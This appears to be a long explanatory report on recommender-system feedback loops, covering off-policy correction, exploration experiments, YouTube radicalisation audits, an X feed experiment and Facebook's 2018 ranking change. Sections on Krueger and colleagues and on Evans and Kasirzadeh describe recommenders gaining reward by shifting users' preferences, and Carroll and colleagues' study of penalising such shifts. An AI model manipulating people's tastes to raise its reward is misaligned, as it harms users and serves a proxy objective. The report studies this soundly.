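The weights also create a security problem, because a fake account's click on an item it was very unlikely to see gets the same enormous weight as a real user's click. Engineers can cap the weights, which limits the damage from both luck and fraud. In the film example, a cap of 20 keeps the estimate near 0.40 most of the time, but only by ignoring most of what the non-fans think.

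Weighting cannot correct for items with a propensity of 0, because the log contains no responses to them. A recommender that always shows its highest-scoring items gives every item a propensity of either 1 or 0. Random exploration raises every propensity above 0, but not by much in a large catalogue. If a platform fills 1% of places with random picks from 10,000 items, an item's chance of getting a particular place can still be as low as one in a million.

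### Learning from an older recommender's log

An operator often wants to train a new recommender on data that an older one collected. Off-policy correction does this by weighting each response by a ratio:

weight = probability under the new recommender / probability under the old one

If a new recommender would raise the non-fans' chance of seeing the film from 0.1 to 0.3, their responses count three times as much. If it would lower the fans' chance from 0.9 to 0.6, their responses count two-thirds as much.

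Minmin Chen and colleagues published YouTube's version in 2019, in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. REINFORCE is a training method that makes a choice more likely if it earned a high reward. Without a correction, the items that the old recommender showed most often would get the most training simply because they appear most often in the log.

"Top-K" means that a platform shows several items at once. If it fills K places by independent draws, an item with probability π in each draw appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. With ten places, an item with π = 0.3 appears 97% of the time, so raising π further adds little. An item with π = 0.01 appears about 10% of the time, and doubling π nearly doubles that. Of the papers that Stoecker and colleagues reviewed, only three, including Chen's, have both simulated and live tests.

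*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, by Karl Krauth, Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan, presents a correction designed specifically for feedback loops. It assumes that past ratings affect the next recommendations only through the model's current estimates of people's tastes, so it is enough to weight each response by the inverse of its probability given those estimates. The platform can calculate that probability itself, and engineers need to change only how responses are weighted in training.

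The method also handles zero propensities that arise because many recommenders never recommend the same item to the same person twice. After the first time, the probability falls to 0 and its inverse becomes infinite. For rounds in which the item could not be recommended, the method substitutes responses from rounds in which it could. In the simplest case, a response from round 3 of 10 gets extra weight to cover the seven later rounds.

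In simulations, this correction predicted preferences better than earlier corrections did, and it could make recommendations less uniform where the feedback loop had made them uniform. But it assumes that a person's response to an item stays the same over time. That assumption fails if recommendations change people's tastes, and the paper outlines an extension for that case. The method also assumes that every user had some chance of seeing every item in at least one round, which a large platform can't ensure without exploration.

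### Why ordinary A/B tests undervalue exploration

In an A/B test, an operator applies a change to one random group of users, the treatment arm, and compares them with a control arm. Exploration often looks useless or even harmful in these tests, because the treated users see more items that the system is unsure about. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google, explains why such tests miss much of the benefit. Both arms share one pool of items, so when exploration in the treatment arm uncovers a good video, the recommender can start showing it to the control arm too.

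Suppose exploration reduces the treated users' viewing time by 1%, while the videos it uncovers increase viewing time by 3% for everyone, including the control group. The test would show a 1% loss, although launching exploration for everyone would produce a net gain of 2%.

A small test also spreads exploration too thinly. If a full launch would give each new video 200 exploratory showings, a test in which only 5% of users explore the whole catalogue would give each video 10. If the recommender needs 100 showings to recognise a good video, no video in the test would get enough.

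Su and colleagues solve both problems by splitting the users and the items together. For instance, 5% of users explore 5% of the videos. Users in the treatment and control arms see only their own arm's videos, so discoveries in one arm don't leak into the other. Each video also gets as much exploration as it would in a full launch. They often put all of a creator's videos in the same arm, since one video's success can help the others.

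Everyone in the experiment has a much smaller catalogue to choose from, so the design is better for measuring what happens to items than how satisfied users would be after a full launch. A small shop may not have enough items to split.

### What exploration gained and what it cost

Su and colleagues ran their experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users. In the treatment arm, they reserved some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. They stopped boosting each video once it had a set number of positive responses and counted only later responses, so that the boost itself would not count as success.

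| Positive responses after the boost | Time allowed | Change in the number of videos that reached this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The gain was still around 50% at 10 million responses, which suggests that exploration found future hits as well as videos for small audiences. The gap between the arms in the seven-day figures also kept widening, because creators in the treatment arm made more videos that later found an audience.

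To test whether users benefit from a larger pool of discovered videos, the researchers ran a second experiment in which each user in the treatment arm lost access to a random part of the catalogue for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, as estimated by a model that predicts survey answers, fell. The loss grew over time and was roughly proportional to the reduction in the pool.

This is indirect evidence for exploration. Removing random videos can take away established favourites, and losing them might hurt users more than finding new videos helps them. Su and colleagues also caution that the proportional relationship may hold only within a certain range, and that adding videos to a pool may eventually make no difference once it is large enough.

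They also tested a subtler form of exploration, in which the ranking model estimates the uncertainty in each video's score. It ranks videos by a random draw from the range of plausible scores rather than by the best estimate, so videos with uncertain scores sometimes rank high. In a six-week A/B test with 0.3% of traffic in each arm, positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. Such a small test can hardly have changed the shared pool, so the gain in satisfied users probably came from people discovering new interests or preferring newer videos, as the researchers suggest.

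*Online Matching* (2023) measures how much exploration reduces engagement in another live system. Its engineers divided a pool of roughly 10 million recent videos into ten slices and let 6% of user traffic explore one slice. Overall engagement fell by only 0.05%. It fell much more in a different set-up, where 2% of traffic explored a slightly larger set of videos. This fits the idea that exploration is inefficient when too few users explore too many items.

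### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

An operator can also trigger exploration by accident. Luo, Yao and Zhang analysed a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users (*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, 2026). Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

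The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 control users. About 18% of the treated users got a reminder, as did 2% of the control users. Instead of going to bed, people watched more:

| Outcome | Campaign week, all treated users | Campaign week, users who got a reminder because of the boost | Later weeks, all treated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time in the app | +2.18% | +13.51% | +0.8% to 1.0% in weeks 1–6, then no clear effect |
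| Time in the app from 1 to 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% | +3.6% to 6.9% through week 8 |
| Time watching live streams | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The third column attributes the whole effect to the 16% of treated users who saw a reminder only because of the boost. These effects are huge for a change to at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user gets each day.

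Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it got little evidence of its mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommendations these users received remained different after the boost ended.

The main evidence for this is how people's feeds changed. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games videos in treated users' recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group, at about 4.1% of the feed compared with 3.9%. In relative terms, the share of anime rose by 2.5% and the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. Live streams, which are outside the short-video ranking system, were unaffected, so it is less likely that users had simply become more enthusiastic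 about the app in general.

But the researchers inferred the relearning from these changes and did not observe it inside the model. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in the later weeks, much less than games. The campaign may also have got some people into the habit of watching late at night, when they might prefer different videos, and the recommender may just have responded to those preferences. Luo and colleagues think habit poorly explains such a structured change across 38 categories. They also report that the share of celebrity videos rose most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups are too small relative to the margins of error to be strong evidence.

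An experiment with a third group could distinguish between these explanations. This group would get the same reminders, but the platform would exclude its responses from training. If the group's late-night viewing stayed just as high, relearning could not be the main cause.

The true effect may be larger than the measured one, because a single recommender learned from both groups and may have shifted the control users' feeds in the same direction. For an operator planning a similar campaign, the safest course is to keep the responses out of the training data and continue measuring for at least two months.

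### Monitoring with a slice of random traffic

A platform can tolerate a small share of random recommendations, although fully random ones would be terrible. For example, it could fill one place in every thousand with a random item and compare the responses with those in normal traffic after each retraining.

| Item's share of exposure in normal traffic | Item's click rate in the random slice | Likely explanation |
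|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | More people want the item |
| Rises | Stays flat | A feedback loop or a push attack |
| Stays flat | Rises | The recommender is missing a growing audience |
| Falls | Stays flat | A loop working against the item, or a nuke attack |

The random slice is also harder to manipulate, because fake accounts can click on an item there only when the random draw shows it to them. In normal traffic, they can search for it.

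Single items produce too little data for a quick answer. On a platform with 10 million exposures a day, randomizing one in a thousand gives 10,000 random exposures a day. If these are spread evenly over 1,000 items, each item gets about 300 in a month. For an item with a click rate of 5%, the margin of error is then about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish 5% from 6%. Pooling 100 such items reduces it to about 0.25 points. Useful groups might include all items from new sellers, or all items whose exposure has doubled in the past month.

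The operator should draw the random items from the whole eligible catalogue, before the recommender narrows it down. Otherwise the random sample will miss good items that the system's first stage never selects. Keeping some of the responses to these random items out of training also gives the operator an independent check on the model.

The slice cannot show whether the normal feed has changed what people like, because the people who see the random items also see that feed. After months of heavy promotion, an item might get more clicks even when it appears at random, and the monitor would record this as genuine demand. To detect such a change, the operator would need to compare people who have spent a long time with different feeds.

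## Feeds that change their users: audits and experiments on YouTube and X

A feed may change what people like and then learn from the changed tastes. Suppose someone watches a few angry political videos because the feed offered them, comes to enjoy them and starts seeking out more. The log will record a genuine preference but not where it came from.

In this loop, the feed changes the person, and that change affects what the person sees later. Recommenders clearly respond to what people click, but it's much harder to establish that they change people. Researchers have argued about this for years, mostly over politics on YouTube.

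### Slight drift with no stopping point

Kalimeris and colleagues studied when such a loop amplifies a preference, in a 2021 paper that Facebook summarises on its research site. They assume that people come to like a recommended item slightly more if it already suited them, and slightly less if it did not. Their recommender scores items by matrix factorisation and then picks at random, with a parameter β that sets how strongly it favours items with higher scores.

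In an invented example with two topics, a user's score for cooking is 0.2 higher than for travel, and the chance of showing a topic is proportional to e^(β × score). Cooking then gets 55% of the feed when β = 1 and 73% when β = 5. If the user drifts until the gap is 0.4, cooking's share rises to 60% when β = 1 and 88% when β = 5. The same drift changes the feed more when β is higher because the recommender chooses less randomly.

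Kalimeris and colleagues show that even under mild drift, a user's preferences never settle unless something outside the loop intervenes. Even a type of content that is rare in the catalogue can take up more and more of the feed of someone who initially liked it slightly. But the result depends on an assumption about drift similar to the one Jiang and colleagues made, and the loop would be weaker if, for example, a user got bored with cooking videos.

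### When changing the user pays

Some recommenders could also gain by changing their users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues consider a system that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They call the incentive to change users "hidden" as long as the system doesn't act on it, and they warn that a change in the training method can lead the system to act on it.

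The period over which a system maximises clicks is one such choice. Suppose, again for illustration, that a user clicks on 50% of a mixed feed. If shown only angry political videos, the user has a 20% chance of clicking on each of the first three, but then comes to like them and has an 80% chance of clicking on each later one. Over ten recommendations, the mixed feed gets 5 clicks on average and the angry one gets 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.2. A system that maximises the next click stays with the mixed feed, while one that maximises the total switches to the angry one, even if no engineer intended it.

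Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the total reward from a sequence of actions, can find strategies that shift users' preferences. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) shows that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do this with simulated users.

### Estimating the shift before launch

An operator would want to know about such a shift before deploying a recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate it from old logs, and they test it on simulated users who behave as follows:

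1. Each user has a taste, represented as a direction on a dial. The closer an item's direction is to the user's, the more the user gets out of it.
2. The recommender shows a list of items. The user picks one at random, with better-matching items more likely.
3. From the list, the user forms an expectation of what the feed will offer in future.
4. The user's taste moves towards one that this future feed would satisfy better, but the user also resists moving far from their current taste.
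5. The recommender sees only the lists and the choices, and the cycle repeats.

Users therefore adapt to what they expect to get. The researchers also made users choose more predictably in two regions of the dial, so that a recommender could increase engagement by moving users there. Because they built in this incentive to manipulate users, the simulation can't show how often real platforms face it.

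A neural network trained on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each estimates the tastes that would explain a user's choices, given an assumed rule for how people choose. It can then stand in for users and predict how their tastes would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

Carroll and colleagues then changed the recommender's objective. It still rewards engagement under the user's tastes at the time, but it also rewards items that would have suited the user's original tastes, and items that would have suited the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations. Random recommendations roughly approximate having no recommender.

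| Engagement judged by | Maximises next choice | Maximises long-term engagement | Long-term, with the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the best of the three by the usual measure, in the top row, but worthless when judged by the users' original tastes. The recommender that looked only one step ahead reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because it pushed tastes less far in the same direction.

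The recommender in the right-hand column does well on the lower two rows because the researchers trained it to. Its engagement, which was about 30% lower than the ordinary long-term recommender's, is more informative. A version trained only on the network's simulated users did almost as well. But the operator still has to assume a rule for how people choose, and real tastes depend on much more than expectations about a feed.

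### Scripted accounts on YouTube

In a 2018 New York Times essay, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube led people to ever more extreme videos. Much early research seemed to support part of her argument. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covers seven studies of pathways to extremist videos, six of which implicated the recommender. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so later studies can't establish what the older system did. The company reported that people spent far less time on borderline content as a result of the change.

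Many studies of YouTube are sock-puppet audits, in which scripted accounts watch videos and record what the platform recommends. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 such accounts. Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds per video. The script then recorded the homepage and followed "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

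The homepage reflected the training. The top recommendation was a very right-wing video for 65.5% of the very right-wing accounts, and a very left-wing one for 58% of the very left-wing accounts. But following the recommendations led to videos that were hardly more extreme. On a scale where 1 is furthest right, the average slant of the right-wing videos that the very right-wing accounts saw rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

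The share of recommendations from conspiracy, white-identity and other problematic channels grew along the way. It never exceeded 2.5%, but up to 40% of the very right-wing accounts received at least one such recommendation. Critics and defenders of YouTube can both cite these figures, depending on whether they count recommendations or accounts.

Audits also disagree about which political side YouTube favours. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* bases its conclusion on an audit with 360 bots. Another team asked real people to click on recommendations by a fixed rule and found a centre-right bias. Even a clear skew may arise only because one side's videos are more popular. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, a recent bot audit, addresses this by calculating what the feed would have contained if plays, likes, shares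 and comments alone had determined it.

### What real viewers watched

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) studied a panel of 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension logged the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers oversampled heavy YouTube users and people with high levels of gender or racial resentment, and weighted the results to match the US population.

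Only 6.1% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of all participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. Of the views, 85% came from participants who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Among participants who subscribed to neither extremist channels nor a broader set of "alternative" channels, 3% followed a recommendation to a video from either type.

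These results are evidence against the idea that YouTube was sending large numbers of ordinary viewers to extremists in late 2020. They are weaker evidence about how the subscribers came to subscribe. A recommendation in 2017 could have led someone to subscribe, and their views in 2020 would then look like purely their own choice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible people may have radicalised before 2019, and that 3% of a very large audience is still many people.

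### Counterfactual bots

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compares what a person watched with what the same person would have watched by relying on the recommender, which neither of the other methods does. The study took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from a panel of US desktop users. Many of the histories came from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare in the population.

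For each history, four bots logged in and watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations: one always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. A recommender that pushed people to extremes would give these three bots more partisan videos than the real person had watched.

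Instead, the three bots saw less partisan videos than the real person had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. People who had just watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more, but the recommender didn't respond to such a run by pushing the bots in that direction.

A separate test measured how fast YouTube adjusts when a user's tastes change. Bots watched either 30 or 120 far-right videos, then switched to videos from a moderate person's history. Within about 30 of these videos, the sidebar became as moderate as that person's, regardless of how many far-right videos the bots had watched. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after 120 far-right videos, and kept showing a few far-right videos until the end of the test.

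This design estimates what the recommender adds to the tastes people already have. It can't show where those tastes came from, because a bot has no opinions to change and the real histories may already reflect years of recommendations. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how the recommender responded.

### Changing the recommendations and asking people what they think

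In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change opinions. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of four recommendations. Half the participants, chosen at random, got lists in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, while the rest got balanced lists.

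Slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberal videos' share of conservatives' choices was 12 percentage points lower with slanted lists than with balanced ones. Yet in most groups opinions didn't measurably change. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted lists shifted conservatives' opinions by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The fourth experiment assigned people fixed sequences that either grew more extreme or stayed constant, and found no difference between the two.

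The null results are informative because the first three experiments could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. But the average session lasted 23 minutes, and an effect of 0.005 per session would have been too small to detect. If that effect lasted and accumulated, it would reach 0.1 after 20 sessions, though it might also fade by the next day. Liu and colleagues say their design can't rule out slow change or effects on a small, susceptible group.

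In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 US adults in August 2021 and again in August 2022 about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their views. They also obtained a year of YouTube histories. They compared 52 people whose answers had become much more extreme with 286 whose answers had stayed about the same. The first group watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance than the second.

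This pattern could come from YouTube slowly radicalising people, or from people with growing grievances looking for videos that express them. The more extreme group's exposure to anger and grievance also fell over the year, which doesn't fit a simple upward spiral. The researchers classified each person by the larger of their changes on two issues, so the more extreme group will include some people whose answers merely fluctuated.

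The study also suggests that the available videos matter. Channels popular with the more extreme group used about 40% more angry language. Changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what people watched, but for anger in the more extreme group, each influenced the other.

### Why the YouTube studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate three claims: that YouTube recommends videos similar to those a person has watched, that it recommends more extreme ones, and that watching the recommended videos changes the person.

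| Study | Who chose the videos | Length | Could it detect a change in the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues | A script that always followed recommendations | 100 videos, then 20 steps | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Real viewers | About four months | No, it didn't track opinions over time |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | A real person's record, then simple rules | 120 videos in the main test | No |
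| Liu and colleagues | Participants in three experiments, researchers in one | One session | Yes, but only an immediate one |
| Chandio and Nithyanand | Real viewers | One year | Yes, but not its cause |

There is good evidence for similar recommendations but only weak evidence, at least since 2019, for steadily more extreme ones. Scripted accounts exaggerate both patterns because they watch a narrower range of videos than almost anyone does and click on recommendations that real people ignore. None of the five studies randomly assigned real people to different recommendations for longer than one session. They therefore could not test whether weeks of exposure change a person, but an experiment on X could.

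### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without X's involvement. It relied on X letting users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid active US users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people, roughly three-quarters of whom had used the algorithmic feed beforehand.

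This design amounts to two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for some people who had not been using it and one that switched it off for some who had.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
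| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on made opinions more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and news questions. Switching it off had no clear effect on any of these outcomes. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues.

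The accounts people followed (third row) most likely explain the asymmetry. The algorithmic feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began following conservative activists. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that, at the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. No algorithm ranks that feed, so the difference must come from whom people followed. The feed data come from a small subsample who installed a browser extension, so the exact figure is uncertain.

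When a feed changes which accounts a user follows, those follows sustain a feedback loop outside the model. If X deleted everything its recommender had learned about a user, the user would still follow the new accounts. Those accounts would also still influence the algorithmic feed, because posts from followed accounts are one of its two sources of candidates. Anyone who gains a follow, including an operator of coordinated accounts, keeps a place in the user's feed until the user unfollows them.

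The experiment may also explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. If the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts it led users to follow, switching it off is a poor way to measure that influence.

Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that the opinions themselves persist is an inference. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently from those who hadn't. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not change the result, but the researchers can't exclude differences in personality.

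In the experiment, X's algorithm pushed everyone in one direction, raising the conservative share of political posts for Democrats and Republicans alike. That differs from the loop that Kalimeris and colleagues describe, where each person moves further towards what they already like. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift in opinion, so existing views probably affected how much people's opinions changed. X has rebuilt its recommender since 2023, and the new version may push users differently or not at all.

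### Resets, switches and lower rankings

A reset can remove what the recommender has stored. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cleared their bots' YouTube watch histories between experiments and found no sign of the earlier topics in the recommendations that followed. Users can do the same, or watch about 30 videos of another kind if they mainly want to change the sidebar. Neither method changes subscriptions. Given the evidence from X, a platform that offers a reset should also show users which accounts they began following through recommendations, and let them unfollow those accounts in one step.

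Letting users turn off the algorithm has the same weakness. On X, turning it off changed what users saw but not whom they followed or what they thought. It is likely to do more for people who turn it off early, before they have followed many accounts from an algorithmic feed.

Operators can also lower the ranking of particular content for the people who see the most of it. Facebook describes a live test in which a large video recommender did this with borderline nudity, for users whose exposure to it had been consistently high. Their exposure fell and their overall engagement rose by 2%. For this content, at least, the recommender had been serving its most exposed users badly, even when judged by engagement.

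Changing recommendations does not reliably change attitudes. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. But a 2025 experiment on X that moved hostile partisan posts up or down the feed did affect how people felt about the other side, according to Gauthier and colleagues.

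Satisfaction surveys can catch content that people click on and regret. But they measure satisfaction only against people's current tastes, and someone whose tastes have shifted to match the feed may be fully satisfied with it.

### Should a recommender answer to a user's earlier tastes?

Carroll and colleagues' penalty has been tried only on simulated users, and better data wouldn't settle whether a recommender should be penalized for changing people's tastes. The case for the penalty is that ordinary engagement measures ignore such changes, so a system could replace everything a person likes and still get a perfect score. A person's earlier tastes provide a standard that the new recommender had no part in creating. People who signed up to find videos they liked also didn't necessarily agree to have their tastes changed.

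But people change their tastes all the time and are often glad of it. A streaming service that kept returning to last year's playlist would badly serve a listener who had discovered jazz through it. Carroll and colleagues agree that nobody should want a system that works to keep tastes fixed, and they call the use of original tastes "very crude".

The YouTube results add a harder case, in which a recommender offers a heavy viewer of far-right videos something more moderate and the viewer comes to prefer it. A penalty based on the viewer's earlier tastes would count that change as harm. An operator who exempts such changes has begun to decide which tastes are good, and the penalty was supposed to avoid that judgment.

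It's also unclear which earlier tastes to use. Most people in the X experiment had been using the algorithmic feed before it began, so the feed may already have shaped their tastes. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) describes a way to recover people's underlying preferences from a single snapshot of their ratings, but it depends on assumptions about how recommendations influenced those ratings. Using random recommendations as the baseline avoids having to choose a starting date, but it makes the answer depend on the catalogue, since random picks from a catalogue full of angry videos will include many angry videos.

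The estimate of induced shift is therefore more defensible as a warning sign than as an optimisation target. An operator could give a new ranking model to a random group of users for several months, then ask both that group and a holdout group the same questions about what they want from the feed. It should also compare which accounts each group has started following, because those follows will remain even if it withdraws the model.

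## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and how publishers adapted to it

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would put more weight on "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, especially between friends and family. By April 2019, publishers and political parties had told the company that the new ranking rewarded anger, and some said they had changed their posts to suit it. This is a feedback loop in which a recommender changes what producers make and then learns from the result.

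Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes two motives for the change. Zuckerberg publicly cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others. Staff also worried internally that comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and that people might eventually leave.

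### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook measured meaningful social interactions (MSI) with a weighted sum and ranked the feed to maximize it. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

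According to an internal note described in a report on the website of the broadcaster KVIA, Facebook based the weights on experiments in which some people's posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual. It used the results to predict how many more original posts those people would write. Facebook gave comments a high weight partly because they encouraged the recipient to post again. It was trying to create a producer loop among friends, but it applied the same weights to publishers, who could get more comments by picking a more divisive topic.

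The invented example below ignores the multipliers and shows the responses that two posts would get from 1,000 viewers each.

| Post | Likes (1 point) | Emoji reactions (5) | Reshares without text (5) | Significant comments (30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a puppy | 120 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 225 |
| Attack on a politician | 20 | 20 | 6 | 12 | 510 |

The puppy post gets more than twice as many responses as the attack post (131 to 58) but less than half the score. If all 20 reactions to the attack post are angry and Facebook stops counting angry reactions, the attack post still scores higher, with 410 points. If Facebook instead cuts a comment to 5 points, the attack post scores 210 to the puppy post's 175. The attack post scores lower only if Facebook makes both changes, which leave it with 110 points.

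The formula also gives more influence to people who comment a lot. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, found that users at both political extremes commented on news more readily than moderates and tended to read more extreme outlets. A higher weight on comments would therefore make those outlets more visible to everyone, even if no publisher changed anything. The added visibility would bring in more comments and raise the outlets further.

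### What publishers and parties did

Publishers could see in their own statistics which posts were spreading. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of its posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If every comment was long enough to count as significant, the comments alone were worth 480,000 likes before multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, while their posts on self-care and animals had trouble spreading. BuzzFeed also had a commercial interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

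Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team blamed the algorithm for making its posts more negative. The team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

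These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that wants to run a negative campaign has a reason to blame an algorithm. A Washington Post investigation, republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), included Dominik Batorski's independent analysis of Polish parties' posts. Batorski, a founder of a social media analytics firm, found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018, which supports the claim that the incentive had changed. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, so he would have missed attacks that parties made through other channels.

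Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local US party pages. Engagement with Republican pages rose sharply on Facebook by the autumn of 2018, but not on Twitter. This comparison helps to separate the algorithm's effect from that of the political climate. The researchers concluded that ranking changes had possibly doubled total shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones. The study shows what spread, but doesn't establish that either party wrote different posts.

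### Measuring the supply

To see whether producers responded, researchers need to count everything producers published, including posts nobody saw. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) listed the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They sampled a tenth of these, retrieved 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023, and compared the years after each ranking change with a forecast from earlier trends.

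After the 2018 change, the political share of posts was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth. But the number of political posts barely changed, so the number of other posts must have fallen short of the forecast. Political content made up about 18% of posts over the whole period. At that share, a 15.5% rise with no change in the number of political posts means that the other 82 of every 100 posts fell to about 69.

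Zaman and colleagues suggest that the new ranking filtered out non-political posts with little engagement. But their data record what pages published, so it is more likely that non-political pages posted less, perhaps because fewer people saw their posts. In that case, the share of political posts rose without anyone writing more about politics, which would be a different producer loop from the one Peretti described. The forecast also can't separate the effect of the ranking change from the effects of other events from 2018 onwards.

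Publishers don't always post less when Facebook shows their posts to fewer people. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues tracked 40 US news organisations as Facebook demoted news and political content (*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, 2025). Reactions to their posts fell by about 78%, while reactions to a comparison group of shops, sports leagues and other non-news pages rose. But the news organisations kept posting at least as often as before. Sharing an existing article takes almost no effort, so an outlet has little reason to stop. Post and reaction counts don't measure whether the articles became angrier, which is the change Peretti and the Polish parties described.

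### How staff noticed, and what Facebook replied

The first warnings came from users, many of whom told Facebook in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse. The usual product measures were less alarming. Tests that August found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, although time spent had declined, as the company had expected. Data scientists later found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and Facebook heard producers' views during the trip to meet European parties.

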